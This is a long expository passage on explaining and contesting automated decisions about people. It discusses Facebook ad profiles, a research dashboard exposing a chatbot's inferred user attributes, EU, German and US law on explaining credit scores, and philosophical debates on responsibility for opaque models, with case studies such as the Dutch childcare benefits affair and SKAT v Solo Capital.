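Even an accurate list of labels is of little use to someone who doesn't know it exists. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users in autumn 2018, sending them to their Facebook preferences pages and asking what they thought. Facebook had listed categories for 88 percent of them, but 74 percent of the whole sample hadn't known about the list.

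Of all the users, 59 percent said the list described them fairly or very accurately, 27 percent said it didn't, and 51 percent were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. People who thought their list was wrong were more often uncomfortable (78 percent) than those who thought it was right (48 percent), which suggests many people mind a wrong profile more than an intrusive one.

Facebook had given about half the users a political label, and 73 percent of them thought it fitted. Moderates were the most likely to say it was wrong, at 36 percent, compared with 20 percent of liberals and 25 percent of conservatives. These figures are people's own judgements of fairly loose labels, so they don't measure how well Facebook predicted anyone's vote. Pew Research Center also notes that the label may matter less to an advertiser than the grouping. Someone who isn't a liberal may still behave like one,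 which can be enough for selling things.

The survey asked about a page that Facebook users could look up. There is less evidence on what people expect from inferences they can't look up. In another Pew survey in 2018, 71 percent of social media users thought it would be easy for the platforms to work out their political affiliation, so many people who didn't know about the page still suspected that platforms could make such inferences. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people react to values that a language model extracts from their chats, asked 20 participants whether they would know a stranger well after reading all of that person's private messages. Eight said yes, though one of them added that the messages would still leave out body language and tone of voice.

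### A display of a chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to show people an inference that nobody had written down. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot that turns a conversation into long lists of unnamed numbers as it works. From thousands of invented conversations, they trained small models called probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these numbers. Each probe calculates

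probability = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀)

where the x's are 5,120 of the chatbot's internal numbers, the θ's are weights and σ turns the total into a probability. This is a points table with 5,120 unnamed rows, but the total has a name, such as "female". A dashboard beside the chat displayed the results after each message, and users could overrule them.

The profile on the dashboard is not quite the one that shapes the chatbot's answers. To produce it, the program adds a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and reads the chatbot's internal numbers at the end of that sentence. The chatbot doesn't need the added sentence to answer a question. To change an answer, the program shifts the numbers at the end of the conversation in a direction given by a separate set of probes. The researchers trained these probes on users' own last messages.

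Chen and colleagues compared the two sets of probes on 120 questions whose answers might depend on the user, with GPT-4 judging whether the answers had changed as intended. The control probes succeeded on 117 questions and the display probes on 105. So the displayed attribute closely approximates something that affects the answers, but doesn't match it exactly. The test shows that a strong enough change to the attribute would affect answers, but not that the attribute influenced any particular answer Marta might get.

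In a trial with 19 people, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time after six messages. Several participants were impressed, but a dashboard that displayed "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right about 86 percent of the time, because all 19 were adults with a college degree and 11 were women. This assumes that the two participants over 35 were under 65.

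The dashboard can be useful even when it is wrong about the user, because it can help explain the chatbot's behavior. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which matched its suggestions of dresses. The researchers saw several cases like this. A profile can also be right about a person but inconsistent with the system's behavior, so people who only check it for mistakes about themselves won't learn whether it reflects what the system is doing.

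By using the controls, people found differences in the chatbot's answers that a plain list of attributes would not have revealed. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. When a participant did the same, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. These settings push an attribute to its extreme, so the effect in an ordinary conversation is probably smaller.

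Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard (6.1 out of 7 on average), although five called it uncomfortable. Most participants were students or researchers with a background in science or technology, so other people might react differently. The dashboard covers only four attributes, and someone had to choose each one and train a probe for it. It wouldn't show Marta whether the chatbot also responded to signs of her religion or health.

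### Profiles in plain language

A simpler approach is to write the profile in ordinary sentences and give it to a language model as text. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that does this to predict whether a comment would change someone's mind. A program generates a profile from the person's earlier posts, and the language model takes the profile, a new post and the comment as input and outputs yes or no.

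The system wasn't built for people to edit their own profiles, but a company could show Marta such a profile and let her correct it. Her correction would reach the model, because the model would read the same text she sees. Facebook's preferences page didn't assure users that their corrections would do so. Marta still couldn't follow how the model gets from the profile to its answer, and the instructions in this system forbid the model to explain its answer. The new post is also her own writing, so it may contain signs of traits she has deleted from the profile.

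Some chatbots keep a written memory of earlier conversations that the user can read and edit. If the program gives the model exactly that text, the user can see part of what the system acts on. The model also uses the current conversation, and some programs search older ones too. If a user deletes "has two children" from the memory and then asks for a holiday that fits the school calendar, the model can infer again that the user has children.

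A model can also respond differently to a stated fact about someone than to a hint in their writing. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares several ways of conveying the same traits to a model, including conversation histories written by real people and by language models. As its title suggests, the results depend on the method. A memory that correctly describes Marta as a 60-year-old may therefore affect the answers differently from messages that only sound like a 60-year-old's.

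Anyone who can edit the chatbot's memory can test how much it affects the answers. Marta could ask the same question in fresh conversations, with and without the line about her children. To find out what the chatbot infers from her writing, she could keep the memory the same and ask someone else to rephrase the question. She would have to repeat each version several times, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the question is the same.

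## What courts and statutes require a company to explain

Only the bank can run its lending model, so loan applicants can't test it as they could a chatbot, by asking the same question again with one line changed. What they learn about a refusal therefore depends largely on what the law requires the bank or the credit agency to tell them.

### Two articles of EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies in the European Union handle personal data. Article 15 lets people find out what data a company holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

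Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. National Law Review gives loss of income, refusal of credit or insurance, and rejection of a job application as examples. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

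A company's duty to explain depends largely on whether software makes the decision alone. If software compares Marta's score with a cut-off and sends the refusal, Article 22 applies. If a loan officer weighs the score against other things and then refuses, it may not apply, and Marta may get her data without any account of the logic. According to National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention, so a company probably can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve".

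The right therefore doesn't depend on how hard the model is to understand. Article 22 covers a four-row table used to refuse loans automatically, but it may not cover a network with billions of parameters if a loan officer considers its output carefully before deciding.

### When the score is the decision

Credit agencies used to have a good argument that Article 22 didn't apply to them. If an applicant complained to her bank, the bank would say that SCHUFA had given her a poor score. SCHUFA would reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

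On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in case C-634/21. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if it is decisive for what a third party then does, such as granting a loan. The agency must then give the explanation, which is sensible because the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score. Such scoring is also unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

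The condition is hard for an applicant to check. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly lets the score decide, while another bank may also look at income and its own records of the account, but Marta gets the same refusal letter from both.

### An intelligible account instead of a formula

In 2025, the same court considered what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. Someone was refused a monthly mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the person asked about the logic behind the assessment, the agency relied on an Austrian rule protecting trade secrets.

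According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, the court required the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Otherwise she couldn't properly contest the decision. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and the court suggested that neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

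The court does not require a completely faithful explanation. A bank could publish all thousand trees of its lending model and still break the rule. Besides the experiment with apartment prices, some evidence for the court's view comes from research for the British financial regulator on explaining credit decisions, cited in Data Protection Report. People who got more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

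For credit scores, the court said that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For the small lending table, this counterfactual explanation would be one sentence about Marta's missed payment. The law does not specify which change the company should describe when any of several would have changed the result, which is a known weakness of counterfactual explanations.

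The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model, such as a language model's guess that Marta was borrowing to cover old debts. They make it doubtful whether a company can rely on an approximation, though the court didn't have to decide that.

No member state may give trade secrets a blanket exemption. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. According to Data Protection Report, some authorities may lack the expertise to do this. Still, an outsider can inspect the formula even if Marta never sees it.

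Some national judges wanted more detail than a single counterfactual provides. In April 2025 a Bavarian regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered a credit agency to give a woman further information about her score. According to the published headnotes, an agency must explain which input data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and a general account of the calculation is not enough. A person may also claim damages, according to the headnotes, if automated processing without enough transparency leaves them feeling powerless.

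A list of weights and a counterfactual are different kinds of explanation. SCHUFA's current points table shows a person every weight, so she can work out any counterfactual. In a model with many interactions between attributes, counterfactuals are still well defined, but a single attribute may not have a well-defined weight.

### The German judgments of 21 October 2026

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores. They later sued, and the dispute reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that SCHUFA's letters contained a table of scores, rating levels and probabilities of repayment, and referred recipients to the internet for more information.

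According to Blasek's slides, a person under the old system might learn that her basic score was 99.62 percent and, if she paid for it, that her score was 9955 for banks and 9988 for mail-order companies. She might also learn that SCHUFA used logistic regression, but not which facts about her had gone into the calculation or how much weight each had.

The regional courts dismissed the four claims. In 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden partly sided with the claimants and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the most important criteria. SCHUFA's spokeswoman pointed out that several other higher regional courts had decided such cases in the company's favour, according to *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*, dpa-AFX's report on the hearing before the Federal Court.

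At that hearing the claimants' lawyer, Axel Rinkler, argued that an explanation has a "preventive" purpose. If people can find a mistake in their score early, they can have it corrected before a bank refuses them a loan.

The Federal Court didn't accept this as sufficient for the claim. It set aside the Dresden decisions where they went against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). A person has the special right to an explanation only if the score was decisive in whether a company entered into or ended a contract with them, and if this affected them significantly. The Dresden court hadn't established that. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), it now has to do so in new proceedings.

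The claimants carry the burden of proof, but the court made it much lighter. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, a claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut this, but the claimant doesn't have to find out how the company reached its decision.

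This would be manageable for Marta, because the free copy of her data lists the scores SCHUFA has passed on in the past twelve months, and she has the refusal letter. The rule is much less useful to someone who sees a poor score and decides not to apply for the flat, because she has no refusal to show even though the score has harmed her too.

SCHUFA said that the judgments confirmed its practice on central points, but the court found that the 2023 letters would not have been good enough if the claimants turn out to have had a right to an explanation. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that the Dresden court must also decide the scope of that right, meaning how much SCHUFA would have to tell them.

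The four cases concern SCHUFA's old scores, which it plans to abolish completely by the end of 2028. Until then, a company may still refuse someone because of an old score.

### The German scoring provision

A new section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, applies from 20 November 2026. It uses the option in Article 22 for member states to allow automated decisions by law. The section (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) allows companies to produce and use scores about a person's future behaviour for decisions on contracts, and credit agencies to score people's ability and willingness to pay. But it restricts the data they may use and requires them to explain the result.

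A company that produces such scores must, on request, tell a person four things in plain language:

- which of her data and which criteria it used
- how the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria with the most influence on the score, are weighted relative to one another
- how meaningful her particular score is
- which scores it produced and who received them

The company must keep the necessary information for a year, so it can't answer a request by saying that it has deleted everything. The person may also contest a decision based on the score, state her view and have a human decide.

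The provision doesn't make these explanations conditional on a refusal. Reuters reads it the same way, and on that reading the legislation has largely adopted Rinkler's preventive purpose. A credit agency could still argue that § 37a is only an exception to Article 22 and therefore covers only scores that were decisive for someone. The wording gives this argument little support, but a court may have to settle it.

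To convey how meaningful a score is, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that proposed § 37a, suggests giving the person a Gini coefficient. In credit scoring this is

Gini = 2p − 1

where p is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who defaulted and one who repaid, that the model ranks correctly. A model that ranks 80 percent of such pairs correctly has a Gini coefficient of 0.6. That number is useful to an auditor, but hardly anyone refused a phone contract will know what to do with it. It also describes the whole model and is the same for everyone, although the law requires information about the particular score. The committee's other suggestion, to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, is much better.

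The restrictions on data may help people understand their scores more than the duty to explain does. Scores under § 37a may not use age, sex, name, addresses, social network data, sensitive data such as health and religion, or payments into and out of bank accounts. The committee explains that payments are excluded because they reveal so much about how people live. Marta's card payments and transfers make up most of her 92,000 entries, and embeddings like those at Revolut depend on such histories. A lender that relies on § 37a couldn't feed these histories into its model. It might instead rely on her explicit consent. The committee also notes that separate legal duties to take income into account still apply.

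The ban on address data could also affect SCHUFA's new score, which gives up to 94 points for the time someone has lived at the same address. The committee wanted to prevent discrimination and close a loophole in the old law, which had prohibited only scores based solely on addresses. § 37a doesn't define address data, and the committee says such scores may never use them, though SCHUFA could argue that length of residence doesn't reveal where a person lives.

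The committee also estimated the cost of letting people contest their scores. It assumed that consumers would make eight million requests a year, that 5 percent of the answers would be unfavourable, and that people would contest 5 percent of those, which makes 20,000 cases. It allowed 15 minutes for each, including collecting the data and writing a reply. That is enough time for an employee to find out that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, but not to examine whether a model treats a whole group of people wrongly.

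The same law puts duties on lenders, based on a new EU directive on consumer credit. If a credit check for an ordinary consumer loan includes automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a human to step in and for a clear explanation of the check. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The word "includes" makes this duty much broader than Article 22, because it also covers checks where a loan officer makes the final decision. A lender that refuses a loan because of information from a credit agency must tell the applicant without delay about the refusal, the information it received and the categories of data it considered.

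### A fine for a rule that anyone could understand

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). This is the largest penalty for automated decisions so far, and it has little to do with complex models. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever issued under European privacy law. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

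The case began when drivers in France complained, 171 of them according to National Law Review. Uber's systems suspended drivers they suspected of fraud, for example of taking a detour to raise the fare. Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* reports that the authority also found the company had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings without human involvement. The authority objected to the automatic decisions and to the lack of proper information for the drivers.

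Uber disputes this and calls the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the company says people now take part in such decisions and drivers can challenge them. Uber plans to appeal, so the fine isn't final.

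A driver could easily understand a rule that removes everyone below a certain rating. But a company that replaced an opaque model with such a rule would still have to tell the driver about the decision and have a human review it. The fine is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would judge an explanation of a model that is hard to follow.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal effects on a person or affects her similarly seriously. If she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, except those that detect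 financial fraud.

Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so Marta could use it against a bank whose loan officer had relied on the model. It also covers the whole decision, so the bank would have to say, for example, that the officer refused her mainly because of the score and gave little weight to her explanation of the late instalment. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and nobody yet knows how much it will add to the GDPR and the new consumer credit rules.

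National Law Review reports that the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind will not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so lawyers may argue about whether the delay covers it too. Even if it doesn't, people will struggle to use the right before those requirements apply, because the right depends on the system counting as high-risk. The first case about the AI Act to reach the Court of Justice concerns a similar right to a meaningful explanation, according to Data Protection Report.

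### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under these rules, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply write that she didn't meet the required score or its internal standards. The same rules apply whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

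The official commentary on Regulation B says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, lenders must disclose a nonintuitive pattern but don't have to justify it.

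The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In an invented example, an American lender with a pass mark of 205 refuses Marta, who has 150 points.

| Factor | Marta's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
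|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 40 | 45 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost the most points on enquiries (25) and the age of her oldest account (20). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her payment record (40) and enquiries (30). If the lender gives two reasons, her payment record comes first on the second list and doesn't appear on the first, yet both lists are correct under the commentary.

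For a score that only adds up points, this is the same arithmetic as SHAP's, with one of the two groups as the baseline. SHAP is therefore a natural choice for the refusal letters of lenders with complex models. A typical program would calculate a share for each attribute, combine related attributes under a heading such as "payment record", and print the headings with the largest negative shares. But for the small lending table, such a program would print the new account as one of Marta's two principal reasons, although the account never changes a decision in that table.

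In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders relying on after-the-fact explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was something else.

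Circulars like these are the agency's reading of the law, and it can withdraw them more easily than it can change a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, so anyone relying on the two circulars should check their current status. Regulation B itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, whatever the status of the circulars.

California has come closer to the European approach. In 2025 its privacy agency completed rules for technology that replaces, or nearly replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology must tell people about it in advance and, on request, explain its logic and how it led to the result in their case. The rules will help few people in Marta's position, though, because California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law,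 including much of what a bank holds on its borrowers.

### When the company can't trace the result

The European rulings all dealt with companies that understood their own models. SCHUFA used logistic regression and knew its weights, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrets, which would make little sense if it had nothing to reveal. In Burrell's terms, the courts were dealing with secrecy rather than scale, where a court can't order a bank to disclose its reasons because the bank doesn't have them.

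Data Protection Report says it is unclear what a company would have to provide in this situation. It adds that explaining individual results could take a lot of time and money, and that the explanations might still be approximate.

The Court of Justice may have unintentionally let such companies give explanations without understanding their models. A bank can find out how a change in Marta's data would have changed the result by altering her record and running the model again, even if it doesn't know how the model works inside. The answer could be exact and useful if the model uses 30 named attributes. But if it uses tens of thousands of individual payments, the smallest change that reverses the refusal might be two purchases at a supermarket three years ago. That explanation would be true and Marta could understand it, but she wouldn't know what to contest.

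The German duty to disclose weights is harder to meet with an opaque model. Even in the small lending table, Marta's new account has no single weight. A lender could avoid this difficulty by using very broad categories and telling her that "payment behaviour" had a weight of 90 percent. But Section 37a also requires disclosure of the weights of the most influential individual criteria, which should prevent the crudest versions of this. Courts would have to decide whether averages from a method such as SHAP count as weights.

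Under the American circular of 2022, the strictest of these rules, a lender that can't give accurate reasons for its decisions may not use the model. A European court could reach a similar result by holding that someone who receives no intelligible account can't exercise her right to contest the decision. Alternatively, it could accept an approximate explanation if the company has measured how often such explanations are wrong. Judges could check this without understanding the model. An expert could take a sample of refusal letters, make the change each letter describes to the applicant's data, and count how many refusals become approvals.

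## Who answers for a decision that nobody can fully explain

A court can order a bank to tell Marta why it refused her a loan, but if the refusal was wrong, somebody also has to correct it and perhaps compensate her. The bank is responsible if a loan officer misjudged her, but if the mistake came from a model that nobody fully understands, some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible.

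### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

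Learning machines don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and learning by trial and error inevitably produces errors. Since nobody had enough control, nobody is responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

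Critics reply that the people who choose to deploy a machine remain answerable for it. Matthias concedes part of this in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he rejects statistics as an answer, arguing that even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best, that doesn't rule out errors.

We rarely demand that much control, though. Suppose a bank knows that its model wrongly refuses three in every 100 good borrowers. It can't know that Marta will be one of them, but it can expect such mistakes and set up a way to find them. The critics' reply is also stronger for lending than for lifts, because a bank can train a model, test it and then leave it unchanged while it is in use.

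Matthias makes the gap look wider than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. If everyone at the bank took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the decision to refuse Marta, but the bank can still owe her a correction and compensation.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several people each control part of a decision. If one employee chose the training data, another set the cut-off, a supplier provided the embeddings and a manager approved the result, each can blame the others. This can happen in any large project, and a bank can largely prevent it by naming one person in advance who answers for the model.

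### Decisions that shut people out

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argued that growing reliance on data mining threatens legitimacy, meaning a government's right to impose its decisions on people, even if those decisions get better. He used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He reasoned that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on data mining limits both.

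Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He argues that citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, for example, they don't need every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

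He also doubted that the problem had a good solution. Resisting such systems would mean losing their benefits, since they can help understaffed tax agencies find evasion and may be less biased than officials. Adapting to them is difficult too. A human reviewer can't check a model that nobody understands, and if only experts understand it, citizens have to trust the experts. Giving everyone a personal software assistant would make people depend on whoever built it. He cited chess teams of people and computers, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too much.

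Danaher's argument is weakest on how much understanding legitimacy requires. He admits that people already depend on experts to explain laws to them, though he would rather overcome this dependence than preserve it. If being able to examine the factors is enough, SCHUFA's points table comes close to meeting his standard, so data mining doesn't have to exclude people. His argument applies more strongly to a tax agency that selects people by their embeddings, because they can't switch to another agency.

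### Secrecy by choice

The law professor Frank Pasquale suspects that companies often choose to be hard to understand. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) describes three strategies. Real secrecy blocks access to information, for instance with a password, and legal secrecy obliges people not to reveal it. Obfuscation hides it in a mass of other material, as when a firm answers a request with 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the result opacity, defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". He wants regulators to limit complexity where financial firms respond to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complex without much gain in efficiency.

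The credit agencies in the European court cases fit this account well, but *EventGPT* doesn't, because the numbers in its embeddings still have no names even though the model has been published.

In a 2016 post for the London School of Economics, Pasquale argued that even if some models are too complex to explain, regulators can inspect the data that go in, restrict what the models are used for and set rules for the results. He wants no health data in credit scores, for example, and anyone can check a list of inputs. But a bank that removes health data may still have records of card payments to a pharmacy, and he concedes that such substitutes can undermine the rule.

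### Accuracy as a substitute for reasons

The ethicist Alex John London defended the use of unexplained models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Tests on patients justified these treatments, whereas many plausible theories about how treatments work have turned out to be wrong. London concluded that a model can be acceptable without an explanation if it has been proven accurate for a particular task.

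In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers thought it too risky to use on patients, because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it.

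London could answer that a proper trial would have exposed the problem, but patients might have died in that trial, while a doctor could see the mistake by reading one rule. A readable model therefore lets doctors find such mistakes early and with little effort, even if accuracy ultimately matters most.

Accuracy is also hard to prove in lending, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it does this for 400 of the 20,000 people it would otherwise refuse, and 60 default. The default rate is 15 percent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. If the model had predicted 30 percent, its prediction was far too high. The experiment costs money, but without some such test, London's defence applies only to the customers who got loans.

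Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge explains a decision by citing facts, beliefs and aims, and nobody asks for an account of the judge's neurons. People are also unreliable when they explain their own decisions. They concluded that we should require only the same practical kind of reasons for an algorithm's decisions.

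This is a good argument against demanding a complete trace of every calculation, but a weaker one against testing models more strictly than people. If a bank has 200 loan officers with equal workloads, one officer's odd prejudice affects 0.5 percent of applicants, whereas a fault in the model affects everyone it applies to. The bank can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer who already remembers the case.

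### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments of childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it wrongly treated as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority's risk model caused only part of the harm, although people often cite the affair as a case of harm by algorithm.

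From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why a score was high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so some parents were more likely to face a check for a reason unrelated to their claim. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

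The parents' financial ruin came largely from a rule known as "all or nothing", since a check alone would have meant only some paperwork. If a parent had received €10,000 for the year and couldn't prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim all €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

Officials added to the damage in 2014 when they stopped the benefits of some 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, without first establishing what each family had done. They also refused payment plans to parents they had labelled grossly negligent, often on thin evidence. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

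If the authority had selected applications at random, it would have removed the model's discrimination, but the selected parents would still have faced ruin. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the money parents couldn't account for, it would have prevented most of the financial harm but not the discrimination. An intelligible model would have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but officials and judges already understood the "all or nothing" rule and applied it for years.

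### SKAT v Solo Capital

Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid out just under 12.1 billion kroner, about £1.4 billion, on 4,170 invalid claims for dividend tax refunds. Danish companies paid 27 percent of their dividends to SKAT as tax, and some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could claim this back. The invalid claims came from "cum-ex" trading, in which a buyer agrees to buy shares by the day a company declares a dividend, but the trade is completed only after the date that determines who receives the dividend.

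SKAT sued in London, where it had to prove that false statements had misled it into paying. In *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the Commercial Court judge dismissed all the disputed claims. He found that most of the alleged statements had never been made and that none had led SKAT to pay. SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent".

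The process was largely automated. According to *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), an article by the law firm Dechert, SKAT paid once a claim arrived in the correct form. The employee who processed the claims didn't have to analyse the statements in them, so he hadn't relied on those statements. English law also recognises "systemic reliance". If a company designs its software to pay on the basis that a certain statement is true, a false statement can deceive the company even if no employee reads it. SKAT gave no evidence that it had designed its system this way.

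The Commercial Court didn't hold SKAT's carelessness itself against it, noting that a fraudster can't defend himself by arguing that the victim should have noticed the fraud. But SKAT first had to show that it had believed something false, and its process had hardly involved forming any beliefs.

This makes the case weak evidence about opaque models, because SKAT's process was, if anything, too simple. Other courts, deciding different claims, have ruled more favourably for Denmark. *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says* (Olivo, 2026) reports that an American appeal court upheld a debt of $476 million owed by four investors and their pension plans. In Denmark, a court sentenced Sanjay Shah, the best-known trader, to 12 years in prison, and his appeal is due to begin in November 2026. The London judgment may not stand either, because the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's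 appeal from 9 to 16 March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026).

Dechert nevertheless concludes that companies may struggle to prove that a false statement deceived a system they can't explain. Suppose an applicant gets a loan by inventing a salary. If the bank uses a points table, it can show the court the row for income. A bank with a neural network could rerun the application with the true salary. If the result changed to a refusal, that would be good evidence that the lie had made the difference, though the court might also ask whether the bank had designed the system to depend on true salaries.

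### Testing results without opening the model

Engineers have long worked with systems that nobody fully understands. The Eurozine essay compares one of their methods, black-box testing, to test-driving a used car without taking the engine apart. Software testers run many such tests, including some under rare conditions.

A bank can test a lending model without knowing how it works, most simply by comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted a 7 percent risk of default for each of 500 borrowers from one region, about 35 should default. If only 15 do, the model has probably overestimated the risk in that region, because chance is a very unlikely explanation for so large a difference.

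The test is much less useful for small groups. If a group has only 20 borrowers and none of them defaults, the model may still be right, because that would happen by chance 23 percent of the time. The test also does not detect a wrong entry in Marta's record.

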